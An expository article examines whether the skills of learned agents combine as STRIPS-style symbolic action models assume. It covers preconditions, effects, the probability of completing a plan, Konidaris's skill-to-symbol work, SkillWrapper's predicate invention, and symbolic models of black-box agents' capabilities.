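# Do the Skills of Learned Agents Combine as Symbolic Action Models Assume?

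## What a STRIPS-style action model assumes about an agent's skills

A symbolic action model lists, for each action an agent can take, the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts the action changes. A computer can use the model to predict the result of a long sequence of actions before the agent carries it out. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing sequences of actions to reach a goal, have built such models since about 1970. The first were for robots whose routines engineers had programmed by hand.

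Many agents are now learned, meaning that their behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include robot policies that turn camera images into arm movements, language models, and software agents that click through websites. Their skills are behaviours with a recognisable aim that someone can ask for, such as picking up a cup or filling in a form. Nobody wrote down the conditions under which a trained skill works or everything it changes, so anyone who wants a symbolic model of the skill has to find these out by trying it and watching what happens.

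Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Learning composable models of parameterized skills*, argued that a robot's new skills need descriptions that let them combine with its old ones, "affording a (good!) combinatorial explosion in the robot's abilities". With 20 skills, there are 3.2 million possible five-step sequences. If the skills behave as their descriptions assume, testing the 20 skills individually largely settles which of those sequences will work.

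### States, predicates and operators

A state is the condition of the whole world at one moment, down to the angle of each of the robot's joints. Planning at that level of detail is impractical, so a symbolic model uses predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about objects, such as holding(robot, key). *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) defines such a symbol as the name of a test, together with the set of all states that pass it. So holding(robot, key) covers every state that counts as the robot holding the key, however its fingers are arranged, and the model treats all of these states alike.

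The usual format for describing actions comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program that planned the movements of the institute's robot. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes each action with an operator, which has a precondition and two lists. The precondition must follow from the facts that currently hold. The delete list names facts that may stop being true, and the add list names facts that become true. For example, the operator for pushing an object from one place to another requires the robot and the object to be at the starting place, deletes both facts, and adds that both are at the destination.

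Two operators for a robot that stands between a table and a locked door look like this:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(key) | on-table(key), hand-empty(robot) | on-table(key), hand-empty(robot) | holding(robot, key) |
| unlock(door) | holding(robot, key), locked(door) | locked(door) | unlocked(door) |

If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, an operator applies when all its preconditions are in *s*, and the new set of facts is

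*s′* = (*s* minus the delete list) plus the add list.

Suppose on-table(key), on-table(cup), hand-empty(robot) and locked(door) hold at the start, and the goal is unlocked(door). STRIPS looks for an operator that adds unlocked(door) and finds unlock(door). That operator requires holding(robot, key), which does not hold yet, so holding(robot, key) becomes a goal too, and pick-up(key) adds it. The preconditions of pick-up(key) hold at the start, and applying it leaves on-table(cup), locked(door) and holding(robot, key). Now unlock(door) can be applied, which gives on-table(cup), holding(robot, key) and unlocked(door). On-table(cup) holds throughout because neither operator lists it.

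This calculation is about descriptions, and Fikes and Nilsson warned readers to distinguish an operator from the routine that moves the robot. In one of their test problems, STRIPS produced a six-step plan in which the robot pushes a box to a light switch, climbs onto the box and turns on the light. The plan followed correctly from the operators, but the institute's robot could not have carried it out because it could neither climb boxes nor work switches.

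The format outlived the program. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research had for many years often rested on the STRIPS representation. In 1998 the organisers of a planning competition turned it into a common notation, PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which according to ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*, a page of a later competition, became the standard language for encoding planning problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the original manual, wanted a language for the "physics" of a domain, free of advice on how to search for a plan. In PDDL the unlocking operator reads:

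```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?d - door ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (holding robot ?k) (fits ?k ?d) (locked ?d))
  :effect (and (unlocked ?d) (not (locked ?d))))
```

The question marks introduce variables, which make this a lifted model, so one description covers every door and every key. A grounded, or propositional, model has a separate entry for each named object or combination of objects. With 10 keys and 10 doors, a grounded model needs 10 pick-up operators and 100 unlock operators, while the lifted model needs one of each.

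PDDL also extends plain STRIPS with conditional effects, which are changes that occur only when some further fact holds. In the manual's worked example, moving a briefcase also moves whatever is inside it. Later extensions attach probabilities to effects, which matters for learned agents because their skills seldom work every time.

### Four assumptions

For the calculation with the key and the door to come true in the world, the robot's skills have to satisfy four assumptions.

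The assumption of *sufficient preconditions* is that success depends only on the listed facts. If the robot holds the key and the door is locked, unlocking works, regardless of the lighting or how worn the lock is. AI researchers recognized early that such lists are never complete. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy noted that the rule that a boat carries people across a river fails if the boat leaks or has no oars, and that a critic can always think of another condition after these are added. He named this the qualification problem. Thielscher, in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, describes it as the problem of accounting for the many unlikely conditions that may stop an action from succeeding. With a trained skill, the conditions can also be common. For example, a gripper may fail on most keys because they are shiny, and the engineer who trained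 it may learn this only from the failures.

*Complete effects* means that an action's description lists every change the action makes that bears on the goal or on whether some later action works. The assumption began as a way to avoid writing out everything an action leaves alone. An earlier planning system by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for each such fact, such as that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, M actions and N properties require nearly M × N of these axioms. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program was complete, instead names only the relations that an action affects and assumes that the rest remain valid. The note accounts for side effects that could be foreseen. For example, its operator for moving the robot deletes any fact about which way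 the robot faces, because the move may have changed it. But a model can account only for side effects it has predicates for. If a robot arm scratches the table each time it picks something up, and the model has no predicate for scratches, the planner cannot take them into account.

A lifted model depends on *uniformity across objects*, the assumption that one description with variables fits every object of a type, so that a test with one key counts as evidence about all keys. Fikes and Nilsson could take this for granted because their routine for moving between two points on the floor was the same for every pair of points. A neural network offers no such guarantee. It may handle the keys in its training data well and other keys badly, and the modeler then has to divide the type "key" into smaller types or go back to one entry per key.

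Finally, *independence from context* is the assumption that a skill's outcome depends on the present state, and not on earlier steps or the wording of the request. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, makes the same assumption about earlier steps when it describes a task as a Markov decision process, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Independence from context is close to true for a hand-written routine, because another program calls it with a fixed command such as "unlock". Many learned agents take instructions in ordinary language, so "unlock the door" and "get that door open, would you" are different inputs to the network and may produce different movements. Language models also receive the text of their earlier steps as part of the input to the next one.

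Independence from context is easy to confuse with sufficient preconditions, since both fail when something outside the description affects success. Preconditions are insufficient when they omit a relevant fact about the world, such as a key sitting crooked in the gripper after being picked up, which a camera could record. If an agent unlocks the door less reliably only because its instructions also mention a cup, independence from context has failed, even though the world may be the same in every respect.

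### The chance of completing a plan

Skills that work some of the time call for probabilities. Write S₁ for success at the first step of a plan, S₂ for success at the second, and so on. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all *n* steps succeed:

P(S₁, …, Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. The rule is a theorem, so it holds for any agent. Its practical drawback is that measuring the last factor requires running the whole plan up to the last step many times.

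The product estimate avoids this work. It replaces each factor by a success rate measured in isolation, from whatever starting position the tester set up:

P(S₁, …, Sₙ) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The replacement is safe when the four assumptions hold in their probabilistic form. The success rate of a step must depend only on the listed facts, earlier steps must have changed only what their descriptions list, and rates measured on one object or under one wording must carry over to other objects and wordings. If an assumption fails, the estimate can be far off.

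Take some invented numbers for the robot at the door. It picks up the key successfully in 90% of attempts. When a tester places the key in its gripper in a standard grip, it unlocks the door 95% of the time. The product estimate for the whole task is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. But the tester's standard grip is not what the robot usually gives itself. Of its successful pick-ups, 70% end in a good grip, as firm as the tester's, and 30% in a bad one, from which unlocking works only 20% of the time. After a successful pick-up, then, the chance of unlocking the door is

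0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%,

and the true rate for the whole task is 0.90 × 0.725 = 65.25%. The estimate is some 20 percentage points too high, although both of the measured rates were correct.

One omission violates two of the four assumptions. The listed effects of pick-up are incomplete because they leave out a change that matters. Unlocking depends on a fact missing from its preconditions, so those are insufficient. The model uses a single predicate, holding(robot, key), for two situations in which the robot's chances of success are very different.

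Adding a new predicate, good-grip(robot, key), repairs the model. Pick-up now has three outcomes: the robot holds the key in a good grip (63% of all attempts), holds it in a bad grip (27%), or fails to pick it up (10%). Unlocking succeeds 95% of the time when good-grip holds and 20% of the time when it does not. The forecast becomes 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.20 = 65.25%, which is the true rate.

One could have reached the same figure without a new predicate by measuring how often unlocking works right after the robot's own pick-ups, which is 72.5% of the time, but that rate applies only to that sequence. Suppose the robot has a third skill, regrasp(key), which turns a bad grip into a good one in 80% of attempts, leaves a good grip alone and never drops the key. The model with good-grip can predict how often the robot will succeed if it picks up the key, regrasps it and unlocks the door, even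 if nobody has run that plan. After the regrasp, the robot has a good grip in 84.6% of attempts and a bad one in 5.4%, so it should open the door in 81.45% of them. The product estimate for the same plan is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 68.4%. Adding the regrasp lowers the product estimate from 85.5% to 68.4%, while the true rate rises from 65.25% to 81.45%. A product of success rates can never rise when a step is added, so it cannot capture the benefit of a step that makes the next one easier.

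The estimate can also be too low. Suppose two skills both work perfectly in bright rooms and half the time in dim ones, and that half of all rooms are bright. Each skill has a success rate of 75%, so the product is about 56%. But both skills always succeed in a bright room, and both succeed a quarter of the time in a dim one, so the actual rate is 62.5%. The product is too low because success at the first step makes it more likely that the room is bright, and therefore that the second step will succeed.

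*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that adds predicates like good-grip to a robot's action model automatically. The system has the robot try out its skills, then searches the record for two attempts at the same skill, one successful and one failed, that the current model predicts would both succeed. A vision-language model looks at images of the two attempts and proposes a predicate that tells them apart. The system keeps the predicate only if it scores well against all the attempts recorded so far.

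### Why the model has to be small

If we can always add a new predicate after a failed forecast, no failure can count against symbolic models as such. We can fit a symbolic model to any finite behaviour this way. For example, given a complete record of what an agent did over a year, we can give every recorded state a predicate that is true only of that state, and every recorded step its own operator, which deletes the old state's predicate and adds the new one's. If the same state led to different results on two occasions, a predicate for the date will separate them. Even where a skill violates independence from context, predicates such as previous-step-was-pick-up or request-mentioned-a-cup can make the context part of the state. The finished model reproduces the year without error but gives no forecasts for situations outside the record.

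Philosophers met this difficulty before planners did. Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which is true only of green things before a certain date and only of blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and the two differ only in their predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia pairs this with an example from Jerry Fodor that bears directly on complete effects. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on, which means that switching the refrigerator on or off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Whether most actions leave most things unchanged therefore depends on which predicates one allows.

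Planning research has a workable answer, which is to prefer the smallest model that fits. In *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, Bonet and Geffner (2019) treat learning as a search for a lifted model that accounts for everything observed with few operators, predicates and arguments. In *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning*, Bonet and Geffner (2022) apply this approach to data from an agent that moves along a row of three cells and carries two packages, one at a time. The learning program received only a graph of 45 unlabelled states and 96 transitions, with each transition marked as a move, a pick or a drop, and no information about cells or packages. The most compact STRIPS model of this graph has three lifted operators and five predicates. The predicates turn out to mean things like "the agent is at cell *x*" and "package *p* is in cell *x*".

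That model is correct for any number of cells and packages. Four cells and three packages give 448 states, none of which was in the data. The three operators cover all of them, whereas a table of the original 96 transitions covers none. Compactness alone does not produce this generalisation, because the training data must also contain the kind of variation the model is supposed to generalise over. When Bonet and Geffner supplied a graph with only one package, the smallest model represented the position of a single package and failed to extend to two.

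A more serious limit to the result as evidence about learned agents is that the package world obeys the STRIPS format exactly, so a small correct model was there to find. The same limit applies to the newer methods in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026), which recover lifted models from records of actions with little or no information about the states. Their proofs assume that a hidden model of the right form produced the records, but whether such a model exists for a trained robot policy is the open question. Gösgens and colleagues also note that earlier systems that used deep learning to extract STRIPS models from images produced models that are "opaque and propositional", meaning that they are grounded and cannot carry over to new objects.

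SkillWrapper comes closer to the case of interest, because its skills are black boxes to the system that models them. Yang and colleagues prove that once the system has resolved every conflicting pair of attempts, its model agrees with every attempt on record. As the year-long diary shows, that much is cheap. Their second theorem is about error beyond the record, and there the size of the space of models enters the formula. In its simplest form, the chance that the model's average error exceeds ε after K episodes of practice is at most

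|H| × e^(−Kε),

where |H| is the number of candidate models. To be 95% sure of an error below 5%, one needs about 200 episodes if there are a thousand candidates, and about 1,450 if there are 2¹⁰⁰, which is the number of ways of choosing a subset from 100 possible predicates. Every freedom to invent predicates has its price in data. The guarantee also requires that the vision-language model label the predicates correctly, and it covers episodes of the kind the robot practised, which leaves out the untried combinations that make a model worth having.

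Yang and colleagues ran experiments in a simulated kitchen with five skills. The learned model solved 40% of problems whose shortest solutions take up to 15 steps, while operators written by a human expert solved 58%. A model using the simulator's own predicates, which unambiguously specify every simulated state, solved 22%, though results varied widely between runs. Evidently, a full description of the state could not replace the distinctions on which the skills depend.

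To pass the test, a symbolic model of a learned agent must be much smaller than the list of behaviours it covers, and it must predict combinations of skills that nobody used in building it. A model that passes only after its makers add a predicate for each unexpected result has recorded those results, not predicted them.

### Chaining and recombination

New combinations come in two forms. One is chaining, which means running skills one after another, each from the state in which the last one stopped. An outside program or person starts the skill that gets the key, waits until the robot has it, and then starts the skill that opens the door. Fikes and Nilsson said they worked on planners such as STRIPS partly because any set of ready-made abilities is finite, and tasks just beyond it require new sequences of those abilities. Chaining can fail at the handover, as with the bad grip, because the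 state in which one skill stops may lie outside the next skill's initiation set, the set of states from which that skill succeeds. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) made exact the requirement that the state lie inside this set.

Recombination means asking an agent to use known skills in a combination or order that was absent from training. For example, a single network might learn the instructions "pick up the key and unlock the door" and "pick up the cup and put it on the shelf", then receive the instruction "pick up the key and put it on the shelf". In a STRIPS model, this is like any other two-step plan. The network may instead carry the key to the door, because keys always went there in training. The robot holds the key firmly and the shelf is within reach, so the handover between skills succeeds. The assumption that fails is independence from context,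 or uniformity across objects if the robot can only shelve cups.

A poor score on a long task can result from either a bad handover between skills or a failure to recombine them. An experimenter can often tell which by resetting the world between steps, for example by putting the key into the standard grip before asking for the next skill. If the robot then succeeds, the problem was the state the earlier skill left behind, and adding a predicate like good-grip may fix the model. If the robot still heads for the door, adding more facts about the key or the gripper will not help.

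## Robot skills turned into planning operators

Symbolic models are most likely to work for a robot with a few separate skills that an outside program starts one at a time. Each skill has a definite beginning and end, and the wording of a request has no effect. The main remaining difficulty is the handover, where one skill must end in a state from which the next can start. Konidaris and colleagues worked out which symbols a model needs to judge handovers correctly, first in a 2014 conference paper and then at greater length in a 2018 journal article.

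### When one skill can follow another

Each skill is treated as an *option*, a concept from reinforcement learning. An option has a policy, which chooses the robot's movements from moment to moment; an initiation set, which contains the states where the skill can start; and a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the skill ends when the robot reaches a given state. The robot can check whether its current state is in the initiation set, but it has no description of the whole set.

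The *image* of a skill is the set of states it can end in. This depends on where the robot starts, so Im(X, o) stands for all the states in which option o might stop if it starts somewhere in the set X. Suppose a plan consists of the options o₁ to oₙ, and the robot begins somewhere in a set Z₀. The sets of states it may be in after each step are then

Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), Z₂ = Im(Z₁, o₂), and so on.

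A plan is feasible if the robot is certain to be able to carry out every step. Writing I₁ for the initiation set of o₁, and ⊆ for "lies wholly inside", this is the case exactly when

Z₀ ⊆ I₁, Z₁ ⊆ I₂, …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ Iₙ.

The goal counts as one more option, added at the end, that the robot can start only from a goal state.

In the example of the robot with the key, suppose that unlocking works from every good grip and from no bad one. The image of pick-up contains both kinds of grip, so it does not lie entirely inside the initiation set of unlocking. The plan "pick up, unlock" is therefore not feasible, even though it works most of the time. If regrasping turned every bad grip into a good one, the image of regrasping would lie inside that initiation set, and "pick up, regrasp, unlock" would be feasible. Both results follow from comparing the sets, without running either plan.

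The condition is both necessary and sufficient, so any correct test of feasibility must be equivalent to making the same comparisons. A model needs only a symbol for each skill's initiation set and a way to compute images in symbols. This partly solves the problem of grue-like predicates, because the skills, not the modeler, determine which distinctions between states matter. The model needs a predicate for a good grip because unlocking depends on it, but it needs one for the date only if some skill works only on certain dates.

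### Skills that always end in the same place

Computing an image can be arbitrarily hard. Konidaris and colleagues imagine a skill that takes every starting state to its own arbitrary end state. A model of this skill would be an infinite list of paired start and end states, which would be useless for planning. But many robot skills are close to being *subgoal options*, which end in the same set of states wherever they start. A controller that moves an arm to a fixed position is a subgoal option because it corrects for where the arm started.

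If all skills are subgoal options, the last skill run determines which skills can run next. The skills can then be drawn as a graph, with a node for each skill and an arrow from A to B whenever every state in which A can end lies in B's initiation set. Any path through the graph is a feasible plan, provided the robot can start the first skill. With 20 skills, checking the 400 ordered pairs is enough to determine which sequences of any length are feasible, including all 3.2 million five-step sequences.

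Few skills end in the same states every time. In the playroom, a simulated world of buttons, lights and a toy monkey, the agent's hand stops to the left or right of a button depending on which side it came from, but it can press the button from either side. Konidaris and colleagues call this the *weak* subgoal condition, where the start may affect the end state but never whether another skill can follow. Under the *strong* condition, the end state must not depend on the start.

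Even the weak condition is too demanding for a robot in a room full of objects, because picking up a key doesn't move the cup to any particular place. *Abstract subgoal options* therefore set only some variables, which make up the skill's mask, and leave the others unchanged. The image of such a skill combines new values for the mask variables with old values for the rest. This is the STRIPS update applied to positions and angles instead of facts. Konidaris and colleagues show how to turn the initiation sets, end states and masks of such skills into a complete PDDL model by computation alone.

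In the worst case, the size of this model grows exponentially with the number of skills, but in the playroom it stayed small. The procedure produced 20 symbols from 20 skills and a state of 33 continuous variables. With these, a standard planner found a 13-step plan that makes the monkey cry out in less than three milliseconds. However, the model is grounded, so it does not carry over to a room with an extra button.

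Some skills satisfy the subgoal condition only after being split up. The journal article gives the example of walking through whichever door the robot is facing, which ends in different rooms depending on where the robot stands. Treating this skill as a separate skill for each door gives several *partitioned* options, each with its own ending.

Learned skills can break the condition in less obvious ways. Suppose a network has learned to pick up mugs by closing the gripper from the right. The robot can then hang the mug on a hook if the handle pointed left, because the handle sticks out of the gripper, but not if it pointed right, because the handle is under the robot's fingers. The pick-up succeeds every time, but what the robot can do next depends on which way the handle pointed at the start. Splitting the skill in two by handle direction repairs the model but adds one predicate.

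With a neural network, though, the final grip may also depend on the mug's tilt, distance and colour, and on the light. Ten such yes-or-no dependencies, if all of them matter to later skills, would split the skill into as many as 1,024 parts, each needing its own data. The model would then start to resemble the infinite list of pairs. Whether a learned skill has a small symbolic model therefore depends largely on how many details of the starting state affect the end state in ways that matter to later skills.

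### Learning the sets from trials

Konidaris and colleagues wrote the sets in the playroom model by hand. When they instead had a program learn the sets from thousands of examples, the results were unsuitable for planning. The hand may stop up to 0.05 units from a button, and pressing works from up to 0.05 units away, so the set of states where the hand may stop only just fits inside the set where pressing works. The learned set for pressing the green button ended at about 0.046 on one side, which left out a small range of states where the hand might stop. That was enough for the feasibility condition to rule out a plan that always works.

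The remedy was to replace sets with probabilities. The initiation set becomes a function Pⱼ(s), the chance that step *j* can run from state *s*, and the image becomes a distribution Zⱼ over the states that the first *j* steps leave behind. The chance of completing a plan is then the product, over all steps, of

∫ Pⱼ(s) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds.

This is the chain rule of probability, with each factor averaged over the states the robot will actually reach. If the skills satisfy a probabilistic version of the subgoal condition, each factor depends only on the skill just before it. We can then measure, for each ordered pair of skills, how often the second works right after the first, and multiply these rates. For 20 skills, this requires 400 rates, while the product estimate needs only 20 rates measured in isolation.

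The regrasping skill from the example with the key fails the condition because it ends in a good grip 94% of the time when it follows a successful pick-up but only 80% of the time when it starts from a bad grip. Splitting the skill by starting grip restores the condition, which is another way to arrive at the predicate good-grip.

Konidaris and colleagues tested the probabilistic version on a computer game in which a character must find a key, open doors and bring back treasure. They programmed nine skills, such as climbing a ladder or jumping left, and had the agent run 4,000 of them at random. A clustering procedure split the nine skills into 39 parts. For example, a jump to the left from the top of a certain block lands on a ledge 53% of the time and on the floor 47%, while the same jump from beside the block ends on top of it. With the resulting model, an ordinary probabilistic planner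 quickly solved the game, whose shortest solution takes 42 skill executions. Random play is very unlikely to contain such a sequence, so the plan relied on the model's predictions about an untried combination. A physical robot also learned symbols from its own sensor data, including one for the cupboard door being open, which is a condition for picking up the bottle inside.

The skills in the game were simple hand-written control loops, so it remained unclear how well the method works with skills a robot has learned. In *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to a humanoid robot that had discovered goals and practised reaching them without instruction. In one example, the robot faces a row of six bulbs. The first lights up whenever the robot touches it, each of the next four lights up only if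 the bulb before it is on, and the sixth lights up and switches off all the others. The procedure turned the six learned skills into six symbols and six operators, which predict the result of touching the bulbs in any order.

So learned skills can behave as a small symbolic model assumes, but Oddi and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the model. They used a learning system that builds a separate skill for each goal, because such skills resemble abstract subgoal options. They also used data from a skill only after it had stopped failing. The choice of classifier mattered too, because building symbols requires dropping variables from the description of a set, for instance going from "bulb 2 on and bulb 3 off" to "bulb 2 on". With a decision tree, this only means deleting the conditions on bulb 3. A deep neural network may classify the states just as well, but there is no ready way to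 remove a variable from its thousands of weights.

### SkillWrapper's search for missing predicates

In these studies the symbols were sets of sensor readings, which are hard for a person to interpret. SkillWrapper, the system that adds predicates like good-grip to a robot's model, takes camera images instead and produces predicates described in English. It starts with no predicates and repeatedly tries skills, invents predicates and learns lifted operators.

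At the start of each round, a vision-language model (GPT-5 in the experiments) proposes sequences of skills for the robot to try. The system favors sequences for which its current model predicts a useful mix of successes and failures, and which include consecutive pairs of skills that the robot has seldom tried. Trying such pairs matters because a skill's side effects show up only when they affect another skill. The robot carries out a sequence, and the system records an image before and after each skill and whether the skill succeeded.

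The system requests a new predicate in two situations. One, described earlier, concerns preconditions and arises when the model predicts that two attempts at a skill will succeed but one of them fails. For example, the robot stacks one item but fails to stack another, and the model has no predicate for whether something already lies on top.

The other situation concerns effects. A successful attempt and a failed one change exactly the same facts in the model, so the model doesn't capture what the skill achieves. This happened with a two-armed robot that spreads peanut butter on bread. None of the robot's other skills depends on whether the bread has peanut butter on it, so no later failure would have exposed the missing predicate. Yang and colleagues observe that most new predicates come from preconditions, because an effect usually needs representing only when another skill depends on it.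 Konidaris and colleagues' weak subgoal condition rests on the same idea.

The system learns operators by grouping the successful attempts at a skill by the facts they changed, with variables in place of the objects. The preconditions of each group are the facts that held at the start of every attempt in it. In a worked example, a robot picks up a bottle and an apple from a table, and then a bottle that is not on the table. The first two pick-ups share an operator, which requires the object to be on the table and deletes that fact. The third has a separate operator. Splitting a skill by its results is a form of partitioning.

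Yang and colleagues call a model *correct* if, for every skill, it predicts exactly which states the skill succeeds from and which states count as successful endings. A model is *sound* if every plan it allows turns out as predicted, and *complete* if it has a plan for every problem that the skills can solve. They prove that a correct model learned by SkillWrapper is both sound and complete. If the first operator's preconditions hold, correctness guarantees that the skill succeeds, the operator gives the new facts, and the same argument applies to the next step. As in the work of Konidaris and colleagues, modelling each skill correctly is enough to model all their combinations correctly.

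There is an exception for plans that pass through an ambiguous state, where two operators for the same skill apply and predict different results. A skill produces such a pair when its outcome depends on some undescribed detail of its starting state. The exception therefore covers the cases that Konidaris and colleagues ruled out with the subgoal condition.

One of the models that Yang and colleagues print contains such a pair. It was learned in a simulated kitchen whose work surfaces, called stations, include a stove and a cutting board. Two of its operators describe putting an item on an empty station, and both apply to a burger patty. One predicts that the patty will then be on the station, and the other predicts that it will also be on the stove, even if the station is the cutting board. A planner can use whichever operator suits its goal. The type "station" is too broad, so the assumption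 of uniformity across objects fails. SkillWrapper's tests for missing predicates do not detect the problem, because they compare successes with failures and both ways of putting the patty down succeed.

The framework also assumes that the world is deterministic, so that a skill started from the same state always has the same result. Many neural policies occasionally fail from states that look identical to ones in which they succeeded. Given such a pair of attempts, SkillWrapper would search for a visible difference that does not exist. It keeps a candidate predicate only if the resulting model accounts for a large enough share of the recorded attempts (60% in the simulation), so it may discard every candidate. The conflict then remains, and the guarantee that the model fits the recorded attempts no longer applies. Yang and colleagues suggest probabilistic operators as a future extension.

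*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) takes that route with a robot arm that picks up objects and places them on or beside others. A neural network learns the symbols, and each operator records how often each outcome followed. This system solved more problems than one with deterministic operators. But Dogangun and colleagues warn that even with accurate frequencies, symbols often miss geometric details that make a plan fail. Their system therefore checks each symbolic plan with a second network that predicts where the objects will end up, and if no plan passes, it searches for one with that network alone. Because the good results come from this combination, they are weaker evidence that the symbols suffice.

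### Results in the kitchen and on the robot

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper mainly in Robotouille, the simulated kitchen. The robot can pick up, place, stack, cut and cook burger ingredients. They used 20 easy problems with solutions of at most 7 steps, 20 hard ones with solutions of at most 15, and 10 impossible ones, such as rearranging a stack with nowhere to put the pieces down. The correct answer to an impossible problem is that no plan exists. The table gives averages over five runs, and methods that learn a model started from scratch in each run.

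| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without its preferences for what to try | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| The simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| A foundation model prompted step by step | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The score on impossible problems means little without the score on solvable ones. With random exploration, the robot almost never managed the more demanding skills, so the system had no operators for them and judged nearly every problem impossible. The model prompted step by step chose each action from the current image, without a symbolic model. It solved almost half of the easy problems but recognised only a fifth of the impossible ones, so its attempt at a plan is poor evidence that the goal can be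 reached. When SkillWrapper's planner finds no plan, that is weak evidence that the goal can't be reached, because the planner also fails on most of the hard problems that are solvable.

The simulator's own predicates did badly because none of them represents whether the top of an object is clear. Facts about which item lies on which determine this, but the learned preconditions are lists of facts about particular objects, and such a list cannot express "nothing lies on this". The planner therefore kept trying to pull ingredients from the bottom of a stack.

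Yang and colleagues also tried SkillWrapper on a robot arm with a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge. It learned from three small scenes, each with only some of the objects and fewer than 10 possible states in the expert's description. The researchers then tested the learned model on problems in a scene with all five objects and 34 possible states. They report that the model carried over to the larger scene and did better than the other learned models and the foundation model prompted step by step. It also outperformed the expert's operators, perhaps because GPT-5 is better at judging predicates it has worded itself.

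A lifted model is supposed to generalise in this way, but the test was small, with five problems in the larger scene and three runs. That scene was also a new combination of familiar objects. More importantly for learned agents, none of the arm's skills was a neural policy. A motion planner carried out four of them, and the fifth, wiping the plate, replayed a movement that a person had recorded by remote control. SkillWrapper treats the skills as black boxes, but engineers had built these skills to do the same thing every time.

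Some of the failures came from perception rather than the skills. On the arm, GPT-5 judged the predicates correctly 86.7% of the time, and all the planning failures came from errors on two predicates about what the gripper was holding. GPT-5 made these errors because the sponge was hard to see against the background. A single wrong fact can make a symbolic plan fail, so an accurate action model is of limited use to a robot that misreads the scene. Newer vision-language models may well make fewer such mistakes.

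In the kitchen, misreading probably also explains much of why the expert's operators solved only 58% of the hard problems. SkillWrapper's gap to the expert, 7 percentage points on easy problems and 18 on hard ones, is therefore a better measure of what its learned operators lack. Yang and colleagues trace the weakness to a superfluous predicate for being on the cutting board, which split the recorded attempts into groups that were too small. In a smaller group, more facts hold at the start of every attempt by coincidence, and the system mistakes them for preconditions. In the printed model, an operator for lifting an item off a station has eight preconditions and involves three items and two stations, while the expert's version has four preconditions, one item and one station. Superfluous preconditions make the planner miss plans that would have worked, and a longer plan has more steps where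 this can happen.

SkillWrapper, its version without preferences and the simulator's predicates all solved between 74% and 79% of the easy problems, but their scores on the hard problems ranged from 22% to 40%. The version without preferences failed to invent an essential predicate in two of its five runs, and the simulator's predicates always lacked one. A model of a robot's skills can therefore do well on plans of up to seven steps while missing a distinction that many plans of up to 15 steps depend on.

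## Learning a black-box agent's capabilities by testing it

SkillWrapper and the procedure of Konidaris and colleagues both start from skills that someone has already separated and named. Many learned agents come without a list of skills. For example, a language model that plays a grid game receives a goal and chooses its own moves, and its users may not know which goals it can reach or what else it changes along the way. Siddharth Srivastava's research group at Arizona State University has developed programs that find this out by giving the agent tasks in a simulator and building a symbolic model from the results.

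### Moves and capabilities

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) uses a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which a hero must defeat a monster, get a key and leave through a door. The agent's primitive moves are keystrokes. A model of these keystrokes built from the game's rules would be the same for every player. It would imply that the hero can get the key whenever some sequence of keystrokes leads to it, although a poor player may never find that sequence. It would also leave out a player's habits, such as always defeating the monster first.

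They therefore model capabilities, meaning what a particular agent achieves with its moves when it has a goal. For example, if the hero in the game is next to a living monster, the agent can reach a state where the monster is defeated and its cell is empty. Retraining can change an agent's capabilities while its keystrokes stay the same. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) describes a program that, after such a change, revises the old model of the agent using a few observations and targeted tests instead of starting again.

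To discover capabilities, their program gives the agent random tasks and translates every state it passes through into predicates that a user would understand. Each change in these predicates becomes a candidate capability. The program then determines the preconditions and effects one predicate at a time. A predicate can appear in a precondition as true, as false or not at all, which gives three candidate models. The program picks two of them, finds a situation in which they predict different results, puts the agent in it and discards the model that predicted wrongly. For example, it places the hero beside a living monster and asks the agent to reach a state without one. If the agent succeeds, the program can discard the model that requires the monster to be dead beforehand.

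The researchers also tested whether the descriptions help people. One group of 41 participants read about the keystrokes, and another of 43 read about six learned capabilities. Both groups saw pairs of images from the game and chose the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that leads from the first image to the second. The capability group was faster and gave more correct answers, probably in part because a few capabilities replace many keystrokes. However, the agents in these experiments were hand-written policies and a standard search algorithm, and the game had no chance events.

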